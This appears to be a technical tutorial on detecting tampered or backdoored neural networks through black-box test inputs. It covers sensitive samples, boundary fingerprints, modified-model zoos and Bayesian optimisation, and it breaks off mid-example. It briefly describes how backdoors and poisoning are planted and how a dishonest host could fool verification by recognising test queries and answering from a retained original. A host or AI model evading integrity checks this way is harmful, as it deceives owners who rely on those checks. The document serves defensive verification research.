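# Using black-box optimisation to find test inputs that reveal a tampered or backdoored neural network

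## What the model owner wants to detect and what can be observed

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Organisations often train a network and then have someone else run it, such as a cloud host or device maker. The owner can then examine the network only by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. Black-box integrity testing is the attempt to determine from those outputs alone whether anyone has altered the weights. It relies on sensitive samples, which are inputs whose outputs are likely to change when the weights change. One family of methods for finding them is black-box optimisation, which searches for a function's maximum by evaluating the function at chosen points, without using its derivatives.

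### A digit classifier and its host

Suppose an owner trains a network to read handwritten digits. The standard dataset is MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The network receives each image as a list x of 784 brightness values and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W, adds constants b and applies a simple nonlinear function φ, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The first layer computes h₁ = φ(W₁x + b₁), the second h₂ = φ(W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on. The last layer produces ten scores z₀ to z₉, one per digit. The softmax function turns these into ten positive numbers that add up to one, by dividing exp(z) for each digit by the sum of exp(z) over all ten. One can read these numbers as probabilities, and the digit with the highest is the network's top-1 label.

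Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. Each step computes the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight, and uses it to move the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The same calculus also gives the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights or the input pixels. Anyone who has the weights can compute all these derivatives.

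*TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019), an early study of the problem, used a plain digit-recognition network with 669,706 weights that classified 98.49% of the test images correctly. Suppose the owner uploads a network of about that size to a host, which sets up an address that accepts images and returns labels, and charges for each query. Some months later, the owner begins to doubt that the address still runs the same network. The owner still has a trusted copy, the original model M, and wants to know whether the network behind the address, the deployed model M′, has the same weights.

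*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018), the paper that proposed sensitive samples, describes how the weights could have changed. An intruder can swap the file during the upload or break into the storage, and the host itself has full read and write access. The paper makes no assumption about who changes the weights or by how much. It leaves out a host that has the right weights but runs them wrongly, on the ground that existing methods for protecting code execution deal with that. Le Merrer and Trédan add the case of a network inside a device that the owner cannot easily inspect, and they assume that the owner keeps the test inputs secret.

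### How weights get changed, and which changes are hostile

The most worrying change is a backdoor, also known as a trojan. The attacker retrains the network, or adjusts selected weights, so that it misclassifies any input carrying a trigger and treats other inputs normally. In an example from He and colleagues, a face-recognition network identifies ordinary faces correctly but labels anyone wearing one particular pair of glasses "A. J. Buckley". For a digit classifier, the trigger might be a bright pixel in a corner. In targeted poisoning, which needs no trigger, the attacker retrains the network on doctored examples until it gets one class wrong. He and colleagues reproduced this on a traffic-sign network, which then misread 98.6% of stop signs.

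A host may also change a model to save money. Pruning sets small weights to zero, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 32. He and colleagues cite a case in which such techniques shrank a large image classifier 49-fold with a 0.33% loss in accuracy, so a customer would have little chance of noticing. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a language model host can likewise cut its costs by serving a smaller or quantised model without telling customers, though it may also reroute requests just to balance load. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested third-party services that claim to serve well-known models. It found that the outputs of one service's "GPT-5" were statistically distinct from those of the official model on two benchmarks, though this result doesn't show why they differ.

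Finally, weights can be corrupted at random. Memory faults can happen by accident, but an attacker can also induce them. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cut the accuracy of image classifiers by 56 to 80% with a single flipped bit. Random changes are also a convenient stand-in for tampering in experiments. *NeuralBO* (Phan-Trong, Tran-The and Gupta, 2023) made 1,000 tampered models by adding noise to every weight of a digit classifier.

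The table lists the main kinds. The accuracy figures for random noise come from Phan-Trong and colleagues, and the others come from Le Merrer and Trédan.

| Change | Likely author and motive | Hostile? | Digit accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Attacker who wants control over chosen inputs | Yes | 93.97%, then 93.40% or 93.69% (two variants) |
| Targeted poisoning | Attacker who wants one class misread | Yes | No figure for digits |
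| Fine-tuning on new data | Host or operator "improving" the network | Depends on the data and the intent | 98.49%, then 97.54% |
| Setting small weights to zero | Host saving storage | Breach of contract, without any wish to cause errors | 98.49%, then 97.49% |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | Host saving memory and computation | As above | 98.49%, then 98.51% |
| Random noise on every weight | Faults, or an experimenter | Only if someone induces it | 93%, then 87.73% on average |

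How much of this counts as an attack depends on the definition. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), reserves "integrity violation" for deliberate interference that makes a system produce the predictions an adversary wants. Backdoors and targeted poisoning fit this definition, but a host quantising the model to save memory does not. Le Merrer and Trédan use a much wider definition, which covers any change to the weights that the model's creator or operator did not make. The wider definition is the practical one for testing, because a changed answer is evidence that the networks differ but does not reveal the motive for the change.

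### Why hashes and ordinary test images fall short

The obvious way to check an ordinary file is to compute a hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes. This works when the person checking can compute the hash on the file actually in use. Here the host would have to compute it, and the host may have tampered with the model. A dishonest host can keep the original on disk, report its hash, and serve something else. Asking to download the model doesn't help either, as He and colleagues note, because the host can send back the original. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, processors with a protected area that can certify what is running inside it, but the host would have to install and offer them. Without such help, the owner can observe only the network's behaviour. The host can manipulate even that to some extent, because if it recognises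 the test queries, it can answer them from a retained copy of the original. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) examines this weakness at length.

Checking the model's answers on ordinary test images may not reveal a change, because whoever changed the network has usually taken care to preserve those answers. An attacker with a backdoor wants to escape notice, and a host that compresses the model wants to avoid complaints. With an ideal backdoor, the tampered model agrees with the original on every normal image x and differs only on x plus the trigger, which the owner does not know.

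Le Merrer and Trédan found that randomly chosen test images are poor at detecting tampering. They altered three kinds of digit-recognition network by quantisation, zeroing of small weights, fine-tuning and watermarking (retraining that embeds a mark of ownership), then sent 100 random MNIST test images to each altered network. Fewer than 2% of the images changed label in every case. Quantisation changed none of the 100 labels on two of the three networks.

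An owner who tests with ordinary images should compare the labels with the original network's, not just check accuracy. When Le Merrer and Trédan tested a digit-recognition network with a planted backdoor, about 5% of the ordinary test images changed label, but accuracy fell by only 0.57 percentage points in one variant and 0.28 in the other. Some images must have gone from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right, or from one wrong digit to another. Tampering by random noise is much easier to detect. It lowered the accuracy of Phan-Trong and colleagues' network by about five percentage points, so at least one ordinary image in twenty must have changed label on a typical tampered copy.

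### What counts as a detection

How much an owner can learn from one query depends on what the host returns. The conference paper by He, Zhang and Lee, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes hosts that return numerical probabilities from those that return a ranked list of the top few classes or only the top-1 label. The last case is the hardest for the tester, and much of the literature assumes it. It is also realistic, since probabilities make a model easier for outsiders to copy and researchers have advised services to withhold them for that reason.

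Let M(x) be the top-1 label that the original model gives to input x, and M′(x) the label from the deployed model. Le Merrer and Trédan call two models distinguishable if and only if M(x) ≠ M′(x) for some input x. Detection means finding such an x. The input can be any grid of 784 permitted pixel values, even one that doesn't look like a digit, and this freedom makes a search worthwhile.

The inputs worth testing lie near the decision boundary, the set of inputs on which two classes tie for the highest score. Boundaries divide the space of images into regions, each with one label, though several regions can share a label. Changing the weights shifts the boundaries slightly. An image that the original model labels 4 with near certainty will probably keep its label, whereas one that it rates 50% a 4 and 49% a 9 may well become a 9.

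Under the definition above, some changes are undetectable in principle. If someone swaps two neurons within a layer, together with all their connections, the file and its hash change, but the network computes exactly the same function, so no query could reveal the swap. If someone doubles all the weights and constants of the last layer, every score doubles. This changes the probabilities but not the ranking of the digits, so an owner who sees only labels cannot detect it. Neither change harms a user who reads only the labels.

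In practice, nobody can try every image, so Le Merrer and Trédan also define two models as indistinguishable on a given set of inputs S if they agree on every member of S. To show how this differs from indistinguishability over all inputs, they set to zero all weights below a threshold in their plain digit network. At a threshold of 0.003, the weights had changed but accuracy on the 10,000 test images stayed at 98.49%, and they found no test image that revealed the change. At 0.004, accuracy shifted by 0.02 percentage points, so at least two test images had changed label, but neither of two different sets of 100 test inputs revealed the change, even though one was designed to be sensitive.

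Since the owner does not know in advance what the tampering will be, the quality of a test input is a matter of probability. Hoque and colleagues formalise it by imagining a range T of possible tampered models and defining the sensitivity of x as

P[M′(x) ≠ M(x)], with M′ drawn at random from T.

This is the flip rate of the input. It is meaningful only for a given T, because an image that exposes quantisation may not expose a backdoor. Hoque and colleagues estimated it with six families of change (fine-tuning of the last layer, targeted attacks, backdoors, bit flips, quantisation and pruning). The corresponding measure for a set of test inputs is the detection rate, the share of tampered models for which the top-1 label of at least one input in the set changes.

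One disagreement is enough to show that the models differ, but agreement on any finite set of inputs does not rule out a change elsewhere. He and colleagues and Le Merrer and Trédan also say that false alarms cannot occur, because a network always gives the same answer to the same input. That holds if an honest host runs the network exactly as the owner does. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of language-model services, warns that an honest provider may serve the right model in a different way from the auditor. The same could happen with a digit classifier if the host's hardware rounds numbers differently, and the risk would be greatest for images very close to a decision boundary. *API-TAIL* also considers a host that sends only some requests to a substitute model. The definition above assumes that a single M′ answers every request, so if the host might do this, one round of agreement is weaker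 evidence that the model is unchanged.

### Two meanings of "black box"

The literature uses "black box" in two senses, which are easy to confuse because both appear in the same experiments. In security, it describes the owner's access to the deployed model. The owner can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights. In optimisation, it describes the information available to a search procedure about the function it is trying to maximise. *Open Source Vizier* (2022), which presents an optimisation tool from Google, defines black-box optimisation as the case where the output f(x) "is the only available information about the objective".

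The experiment of Phan-Trong and colleagues contains both kinds of black box. Their search looks for images with a high score, which measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. Computing the score requires derivatives with respect to the weights, and therefore full access to the network, which the owner has because the search runs on the original. The owner still chooses to treat the score as a black box during the search. The procedure proposes an image, receives its score, and proposes another image, without using any information about how the score was computed. Only after the search does the owner send the finished images to the deployed model and compare labels. The deployed model is a black box because the host restricts access to it.

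He and colleagues, whose search does follow gradients, divide their approach into the same two stages, "white-box" generation of the samples and "black-box" use. Le Merrer and Trédan also separate what the tester knows about the original model from what the tester knows about the remote one. Some of their methods need the original's weights, but another builds images from random black and white pixels and requires only the input format.

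In one exception, the person designing the tests cannot inspect the original model either. Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *PublicCheck*, consider a broker who markets a model that somebody else developed and who may receive it as a sealed executable file. They use "black-box" for both the design of the test inputs and the later check. Such a broker cannot compute derivatives with respect to the weights, which rules out the score that Phan-Trong and colleagues maximise. Wang and colleagues instead look for images close to a decision boundary, using a search that needs only the model's answers. The broker therefore needs a derivative-free search. The owner of the digit classifier has the weights and could follow gradients, so black-box optimisation there needs a justification other than lack of access.

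## Deciding what the search should maximise

The search should rank candidate images by a score that is high when tampering is likely to change the digit classifier's answer. The flip rate defined above is such a score, but measuring it requires a collection of tampered models, and the owner doesn't know what tampering to expect. He et al. avoided this problem by using a score that depends only on the original model. Later researchers have either maximised the same score by other means or proposed a replacement.

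### From the ideal difference to a computable score

Write f(W, x) for the list of ten probabilities that a network with weights W gives to image x, and Δw for the change that somebody makes to the weights. The ideal test image maximises

‖f(W + Δw, x) − f(W, x)‖²,

which is the sum, over the ten digits, of the squared change in probability. An owner who knew Δw could compute this for any image by running both networks. Since Δw is unknown, He and colleagues look for a quantity that stands in for the difference without containing it.

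Their first step is a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a known point by a straight line. For the probability of digit i,

fᵢ(W + Δw, x) ≈ fᵢ(W, x) + gᵢ · Δw.

Here gᵢ is the list of derivatives of that probability with respect to every weight, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the size of Δw, so it is good for small changes but can be poor for large ones. Under this approximation, the squared change in probability i is roughly (gᵢ · Δw)².

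This still contains the unknown Δw. The second step removes it: He and colleagues write that (gᵢ · Δw)² is proportional to ‖gᵢ‖², the sum of the squared derivatives. Adding up over the ten digits gives their score, which they call the sensitivity:

S(x) = ‖g₀‖² + ‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g₉‖².

The score S(x) is the sum of the squared derivatives of each output with respect to each weight. It equals the squared Frobenius norm of the matrix of these derivatives, which has a row for each output and a column for each weight.

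He and colleagues maximise the score under two constraints. Every pixel must stay within its permitted range, and the image must stay close to a natural image so that the host doesn't notice anything odd. The second constraint limits the score. When they dropped it in a demonstration on a face-recognition network, the score rose steeply from a low value at the natural image, while the image became less and less like the original.

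They also restrict W to the weights of the last layer, arguing that every attack they know of has to modify that layer and that the output is most sensitive to it. This saves a great deal of computation, since the last layer can be a small part of the network. In Le Merrer and Trédan's digit network, it holds less than 1% of the weights. But the first reason no longer holds in general, because CGCL-codes' *BIV Benchmark*, a toolbox for evaluating integrity tests, includes a form of tampering that freezes the last layers and so changes none of the weights in the score. The score may still pick out useful images, since changes in earlier layers alter the last layer's input, but the derivation no longer explains why it should.

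### What it takes to drop the weight change

Replacing (gᵢ · Δw)² with ‖gᵢ‖² is the weak point of the derivation. The first quantity equals ‖gᵢ‖² times ‖Δw‖² times the squared cosine of the angle between gᵢ and Δw. For a given act of tampering, ‖Δw‖² is the same for every image, so leaving it out doesn't affect the ranking. The score also leaves out the angle, which differs from image to image and so can change the ranking.

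There is a case in which ignoring it is justified. Suppose tampering adds independent random noise to each weight, with mean zero and the same variance σ² everywhere. With two weights, the squared change is

(g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂)² = g₁²δ₁² + g₂²δ₂² + 2g₁g₂δ₁δ₂.

The two noise values are independent and centred on zero, so the last term averages to zero. Each δ² averages σ², which leaves σ²(g₁² + g₂²). The same holds for any number of weights, so the expected squared change in the outputs is σ²S(x), to first order. For this kind of tampering, the image with the highest score is therefore the one whose probabilities change most on average.

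An image with a high score can still miss a particular change to the weights. Suppose a network has one output and two weights, and the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights are (3, 0) for image A and (0, 1) for image B. Their scores are 9 and 1, so the search would choose A. But if someone adds 0.1 to the second weight and leaves the first alone, the output for B changes by 0.1 and the output for A doesn't change. To first order, the squared change in the outputs is at most S(x) times ‖Δw‖², so a low score rules an image out as a test for small changes, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the image will reveal any particular one.

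Random noise on every weight satisfies the assumption by construction, so the digit experiment of Phan-Trong and colleagues is a favourable case for this score. Quantisation comes fairly close, since rounding errors are small and scattered, though their typical size can differ between layers. Pruning doesn't fit well because it sets small weights to zero and leaves large ones unchanged. A backdoor fits worst, because retraining moves many weights together in whatever direction makes the trigger work. An owner who expects some weights to vary more than others could multiply each squared derivative by the expected variance of that weight, but this requires a guess about the tampering, which the score was meant to avoid.

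### A two-class example

To see which images the score favours, suppose a network distinguishes only two digits, 4 and 9, and W is restricted to the last layer, as He and colleagues do. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers h, the feature vector. The last layer multiplies h by one list of weights for each digit, giving z₄ = w₄ · h and z₉ = w₉ · h (leaving out the constants). Softmax turns these into a probability p for 4 and 1 − p for 9.

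The derivative of p with respect to z₄ is p(1 − p), and with respect to z₉ it is −p(1 − p). The derivative of each z with respect to its own weights is h. By the chain rule, the derivatives of p are therefore p(1 − p)h for the weights of 4 and −p(1 − p)h for the weights of 9. The other output, 1 − p, has the same derivatives with the signs reversed. That makes four blocks, and the squares in each add up to p²(1 − p)²‖h‖², so

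S(x) = 4p²(1 − p)²‖h‖².

The part that depends on p is largest at p = 0.5, on the decision boundary, and falls quickly on either side. With a feature vector of length 1, the score is 0.25 at the boundary and about 0.0004 when the network gives one class a probability of 99%. A search that maximises the score therefore tends to move towards the boundary, even though the boundary does not appear in the derivation.

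But the search can also raise the score by lengthening the feature vector, because the score grows with the square of that length. The table gives the score for an image whose feature vector has length 1, then the length the vector would need to match the score of 0.25 at the boundary.

| Probability of the preferred digit | Score with feature length 1 | Feature length needed for a score of 0.25 |
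|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.032 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.0004 | 25 |

An image that the network classifies with 90% confidence can therefore score as well as one on the decision boundary if it produces last-layer inputs about three times as large. The limits on pixel values and on distance from a natural image restrict how far a search can exploit this.

The formula also shows that if a neuron is inactive for an image, its entry of h is zero, and so are the derivatives for all the weights attached to it. That image cannot reveal a change in those weights, however high its total score. According to He and colleagues, who also observed this, it is the main reason a single sensitive sample may fail.

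### Why a large change in probability can leave the label alone

So far the aim has been to change the probabilities. But the owner in the hard case sees only the top-1 label, which can stay the same even when the probabilities change a lot. Suppose tampering lowers the probability of a 4 from 0.90 to 0.60 for one image. The ideal difference is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, but the label is still 4. For a second image, the probability of a 4 falls from 0.51 to 0.49. The ideal difference is only 0.0008, less than a two-hundredth as much, but the label changes to 9. So even an owner who knew Δw and could maximise the ideal difference exactly might choose an image whose label doesn't change.

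The two-class network shows how far apart the two aims can be. The label changes when tampering reverses the sign of the margin m = z₄ − z₉, which equals the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If every last-layer weight receives independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the margin changes by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ√2‖h‖. The flip rate is then the probability that a standard normal variable falls below

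−m / (σ√2‖h‖).

Two images in the table have the same sensitivity score, 0.25, but one is an excellent test for a label-only host and the other is worthless. The first lies on the boundary, so its margin is zero and its flip rate is 50% at any noise level. The second has p = 0.9 and a feature vector of length 2.8, which gives a margin of 2.2. With σ = 0.1, the margin's standard deviation is 0.39, so the label flips only if the noise lowers the margin by at least 5.6 standard deviations. That happens in about one in 90 million tampered models.

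Experiments by He and colleagues confirm that labels carry less information than probabilities. They planted a backdoor in a face-recognition network and measured how often a single sensitive sample failed to detect it. The sample missed the backdoor 5.93% of the time when the host returned only the top-1 label, 0.43% when it also returned that label's probability to two decimal places, and 0.00% when it returned all the probabilities to two decimal places. The score suits an owner who receives probabilities. It also worked well here with labels alone, but much less well for other changes. After the researchers compressed a different network to a quarter of its size, one sample missed the change 48.93% of the time when only labels were returned.

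For labels, the expression above suggests a better target, the margin divided by its sensitivity to the weights. A search can reduce this ratio by moving the image closer to the boundary or by making the margin more sensitive to the weights. Near the boundary, a small increase in sensitivity has a large effect. Two recent methods use these two approaches.

### Aiming for the boundary directly

The simplest alternative to the sensitivity score is to look for inputs on which the network's top two labels tie. Wang and colleagues did this with a generative model, a network that produces images from short codes. According to Hoque and colleagues, the method alters the code of a real image until the generated image's label changes, and keeps images from around that point.

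Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, aimed for places where several classes tie at once. Their method, IBSF, starts from a normal image, takes the K classes that the network ranks highest for it, and changes the pixels slightly to maximise

−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K),

where p₁ to p_K are the probabilities of those classes. This is a partial version of Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities spreads out. For K of three or more, the maximum lies where each class has probability 1/K and all other classes have none. (For K = 2 the maximum is slightly off: each of the two classes gets about 37%, and the remaining 26% goes to other classes.)

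The paper offers a proof that ties between more classes are more sensitive to tampering. It defines sensitivity as the expected cross-entropy between the outputs before and after tampering. Cross-entropy is a common measure of mismatch between two sets of probabilities. The proof assumes that tampering is equally likely to shift the local boundary in any direction, so the average change in each output is zero. The expected cross-entropy then equals the entropy of the original outputs, which is log K at a K-way tie and so increases with K.

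The proof shows less than it appears to, because the formula no longer depends on the tampering once the average change is zero. The "sensitivity" at a K-way tie is log K whether the tampering is severe, slight or absent. It therefore measures how undecided the original network is, and connecting this to changed labels requires a separate argument.

If K classes are tied and tampering shifts their scores by independent random amounts from the same distribution, each class is equally likely to come out on top afterwards. The label therefore flips with probability (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for a two-way tie and 90% for a ten-way tie. The sensitivity score of He and colleagues ranks these points in the opposite order. Repeating the last-layer calculation for K tied classes gives (K − 1)/K² times ‖h‖², which for a feature vector of length 1 is 0.25 for two classes and 0.09 for ten. The score is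 lower for a ten-way tie because each class has a probability of only 10%, so a small shift in the scores barely changes any output probability, even though it can easily change which class is on top.

Bai and colleagues found that detection improved with K. They tested on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), a collection of German traffic signs, and ImageNet (a large set of everyday photographs). For each of six kinds of tampering, they made ten altered models and queried each model 100 times with samples drawn from a pool of 1,000. On CIFAR-10, a single two-way sample detected targeted attacks 35.7% of the time, and a single ten-way sample detected them 65.2% of the time. Both rates are below the 50% and 90% that independent shifts would give, as one might expect when the attacker is trying to make as small a change as possible.

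Boundary points mostly did better than sensitive samples. At K = 10, a single IBSF sample outperformed a sensitive sample by up to 16.7% on CIFAR-10 and 18.5% on traffic signs. The exception was trojan attacks at K = 2, where sensitive samples did better by 3.7% and 2.1% respectively. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the last layer, which trojan attacks change heavily and sensitive samples are designed to test. That explanation is plausible and fits the derivation of the sensitivity score, which is most useful when the tampering affects the weights used to calculate it.

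These flip rates don't show the drawback of an exact tie: since rounding differences can cause false alarms there, a careful owner leaves some margin. For a given margin, steepness matters again. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, combined the two ideas by placing samples near steep decision boundaries, where the outputs respond strongly to changes in the weights. In the form given by Hoque and colleagues, the method minimises

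variance(z₁, …, z_K) − λ‖(z₁, …, z_K)‖,

where the z's are the K highest scores before softmax and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term makes the scores equal, which puts the image at a tie. The second makes them large.

The two terms don't conflict, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Two classes are equally probable whether their scores are both 2 or both 20. Large scores are useful because each score is a product of weights and features, so raising all of them tends to require a long feature vector. The longer that vector is, the more the scores change when the last-layer weights change. The second term therefore partly substitutes for the Frobenius norm, without requiring derivatives with respect to the weights. Bai and colleagues report that SDBF beats earlier label-only methods in both sensitivity and efficiency.

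### Testing against deliberately modified copies

All the scores so far are indirect, in that they describe the original network and rely on an argument about what tampering would do to it. The owner could instead make some tampered models and see which images expose them. After preparing M modified copies of the original, with weights W₁ to W_M, the owner would score an image by the average disagreement

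(1/M) × [D(x, W₁) + … + D(x, W_M)],

where D(x, Wⱼ) measures how much copy j differs from the original on x. If D is 1 when the top-1 labels differ and 0 when they agree, this average estimates the flip rate itself, for whatever mixture of changes the copies represent. It needs no Taylor expansion and no assumption that changes are small or independent, and it counts labels if labels are what the host returns.

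MiSentry, which Chaoxiang He, Xiaofan Bai and colleagues presented in 2024 in *Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models*, follows this plan. Hoque and colleagues describe it as using meta-learning to maximise the divergence in predictions between the original model and a "zoo" of modified variants. It also keeps the entropy of the outputs within a range taken from genuine images, to make the test inputs less conspicuous. The code, hosted by the CGCL-codes account, can make tampered models for digits and other images by fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning, several kinds of poisoning, and "unlearning", which removes knowledge from a network.

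The weakness of this approach is that the owner has to choose the copies, and that choice can favour some kinds of attack, whereas the sensitivity score isn't designed to favour any one kind. A small zoo also gives only a coarse estimate of the flip rate. With twelve copies, an image whose true flip rate is 50% will often show anything between 35% and 65%, and a search that tries thousands of images will tend to pick those whose flip rate on these twelve is high by chance. The owner should therefore measure the flip rate of the chosen images again on copies not used in the search.

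### How often each kind of input changes label

Hoque and colleagues compared all these objectives under the same conditions in 2026. They used three network architectures on each of three image sets, none of them handwritten digits. For each of the nine combinations, they made 30 modified models, five from each of six families, and sent 500 inputs of each kind to each one. The table gives the average flip rates in percent. "PublicCheck" is the generative method of Wang and colleagues.

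| Change to the model | Sensitive samples | IBSF | SDBF | PublicCheck | MiSentry | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 0.01 | 15.47 | 21.36 | 2.46 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Targeted attack | 18.88 | 13.19 | 18.95 | 5.61 | 4.48 | 0.86 |
| Backdoor | 30.61 | 76.25 | 79.42 | 49.76 | 38.71 | 6.44 |
| Bit flips | 0.03 | 47.24 | 48.01 | 25.74 | 10.02 | 2.33 |
| Quantisation | 18.76 | 61.04 | 66.39 | 51.72 | 43.02 | 21.09 |
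| Pruning | 9.68 | 61.39 | 62.04 | 40.84 | 28.06 | 11.61 |
| Average | 12.99 | 45.76 | 49.36 | 29.35 | 20.80 | 7.09 |

The methods that aim for multi-way ties perform much better. SDBF's relative lead over IBSF is largest for last-layer fine-tuning and targeted attacks, the changes that flip the fewest IBSF samples. We would expect this from the ratio of margin to steepness, because when tampering moves the scores only a little, a sample that isn't exactly on the boundary needs the extra steepness to flip.

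Sensitive samples changed label less often than ordinary images in four of the six families, including last-layer fine-tuning, which alters exactly the weights that the score covers. Taken at face value, this result would seriously undermine the objective of He and colleagues.

The low figures, however, may reflect the variant Hoque and colleagues used more than the original score, which Bai and colleagues found to be competitive with two-way boundary points against trojan attacks. The variant is based on the gradient of an aggregate of log-probabilities over a fixed subset of classes, rather than the Frobenius norm of the probabilities' derivatives, and the logarithm makes a large difference. In the two-class example, the squared gradient of log p is 2(1 − p)²‖h‖², which is greatest when p is near zero and the network is almost certain of the other digit. If one adds the two log-probabilities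 before taking the gradient, the result is 2(1 − 2p)²‖h‖², which is zero at the boundary. Either version can steer the search away from the images most likely to flip.

MiSentry's modest results also call for some caution, because Hoque and colleagues wrote their own versions of MiSentry and SDBF and gave MiSentry twelve modified models per combination. Its entropy limit probably lowers its performance too, since networks are confident about most genuine images and the limit keeps them from being much less confident about test inputs. An owner who doesn't mind conspicuous test inputs could drop the limit. The table is therefore good evidence for using multi-way ties as the objective, but weaker evidence against using modified copies.

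### What each objective asks of the search

The objectives also differ in how much computation they require. Calculating the Frobenius score for one image requires derivatives with respect to the weights. A search that follows the score's gradient has to differentiate those derivatives again with respect to the pixels, which is slow on large networks. Using one graphics card, Bai and colleagues (2024) took 141 seconds to generate each sensitive sample on a 50-layer ImageNet network and 3.9 seconds for each IBSF sample. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the times were 1.3 and 0.17 seconds, so computation time is not a major obstacle for a digit classifier.

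The boundary objectives need only the original's outputs to score an image, though IBSF and SDBF both use gradients to improve it. Measuring disagreement with modified copies also requires no derivatives with respect to the weights, because the owner only runs the image through the original and the M copies and compares their answers. If the comparison uses top-1 labels, the score changes only in steps of 1/M, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is zero almost everywhere. A gradient-based method like MiSentry therefore needs a smooth measure of divergence, but a black-box optimiser can use the label-based score directly.

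Researchers first applied black-box optimisation to the Frobenius score. Bai and colleagues describe two attempts to keep He and colleagues' objective but replace the search method. The first, in 2021, used constraint solvers, which are programs that look for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The second, in 2022, used Bayesian optimisation.

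## Bayesian optimisation in a compressed image space

The 2022 method, published in *Knowledge-Based Systems*, extends a conference paper by Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues (2019), *Detection of Compromised Models Using Bayesian Optimization*. That paper introduced Bayesian Optimization for Compromise Detection (BCD) and identified three difficulties: the owner doesn't know the altered model, images have many dimensions, and the problem is non-convex, so a search that only climbs uphill can get stuck on a minor peak. The sensitivity score addresses the owner's lack of knowledge about the altered model. Bayesian optimisation addresses the non-convexity because it looks for the highest peak overall. But ordinary Bayesian optimisation works poorly with many variables, so BCD compresses the images before it searches.

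### The procedure on a one-dimensional example

Bayesian optimisation suits functions that are slow to evaluate. In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, Frazier (2018) considers functions that take minutes or hours per evaluation, with budgets of a few hundred evaluations. The procedure evaluates a few scattered points and fits a surrogate model to the results. It then repeatedly uses the surrogate to choose the next point, evaluates that point, and refits the surrogate until the budget runs out.

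The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before any evaluation, it gives every image's score the same normal distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the scores of two images vary together. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where s is the standard deviation before any evaluation and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which scores stay similar. After n evaluations with scores y, and taking the prior mean as zero, the prediction for a new image x is a normal distribution with

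mean μ(x) = kᵀK⁻¹y and variance σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k.

K is the n by n table of kernel values between the evaluated images, and k is the list of kernel values between x and each of them. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed scores. The variance is zero at each evaluated image and approaches s² far from all of them.

An acquisition function turns the mean and variance into one number that says how useful it would be to evaluate x. Expected improvement is the average amount by which x would beat the best score so far, y*, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

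EI(x) = (μ − y*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − y*)/σ.

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable and φ is its density. The other common choice is the upper confidence bound, which *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) writes as

UCB(x) = μ(x) + √β σ(x),

where a larger β favours unexplored points. Both functions are cheap to compute, so an ordinary optimiser can find their maximum.

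Suppose we blend an image of a 4 with an image of a 9 and give the blends to the two-class network, where t = 0 is the pure 4 and t = 1 the pure 9. Suppose also that every blend has a feature vector of length 2 and a margin of 10(0.6 − t). The sensitivity score is then 16p²(1 − p)², which peaks at 1 on the decision boundary, t = 0.6. The search cannot use this formula and can only request the score at t = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. Let s = 0.5, ℓ = 0.2 and √β = 2.

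The search starts at t = 0.1 and t = 0.9, where the scores are 0.001 and 0.033. The correlation between the score at t = 0.5 and the score at either starting point is exp(−0.4²/0.08), or 0.14, so the two evaluations give almost no information about the score there. The predicted mean at t = 0.5 is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Both acquisition functions are highest at t = 0.5 because it is the point farthest from those already evaluated. The search evaluates this point next and gets a score of 0.62.

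With three evaluations, the predictions for the most promising blends are as follows.

| t | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.334 | 0.295 | 0.026 | 0.924 |
| 0.4 | 0.532 | 0.208 | 0.047 | 0.948 |
| 0.6 | 0.541 | 0.208 | 0.050 | 0.957 |
| 0.7 | 0.353 | 0.295 | 0.030 | 0.943 |
| 0.8 | 0.159 | 0.211 | 0.001 | 0.581 |

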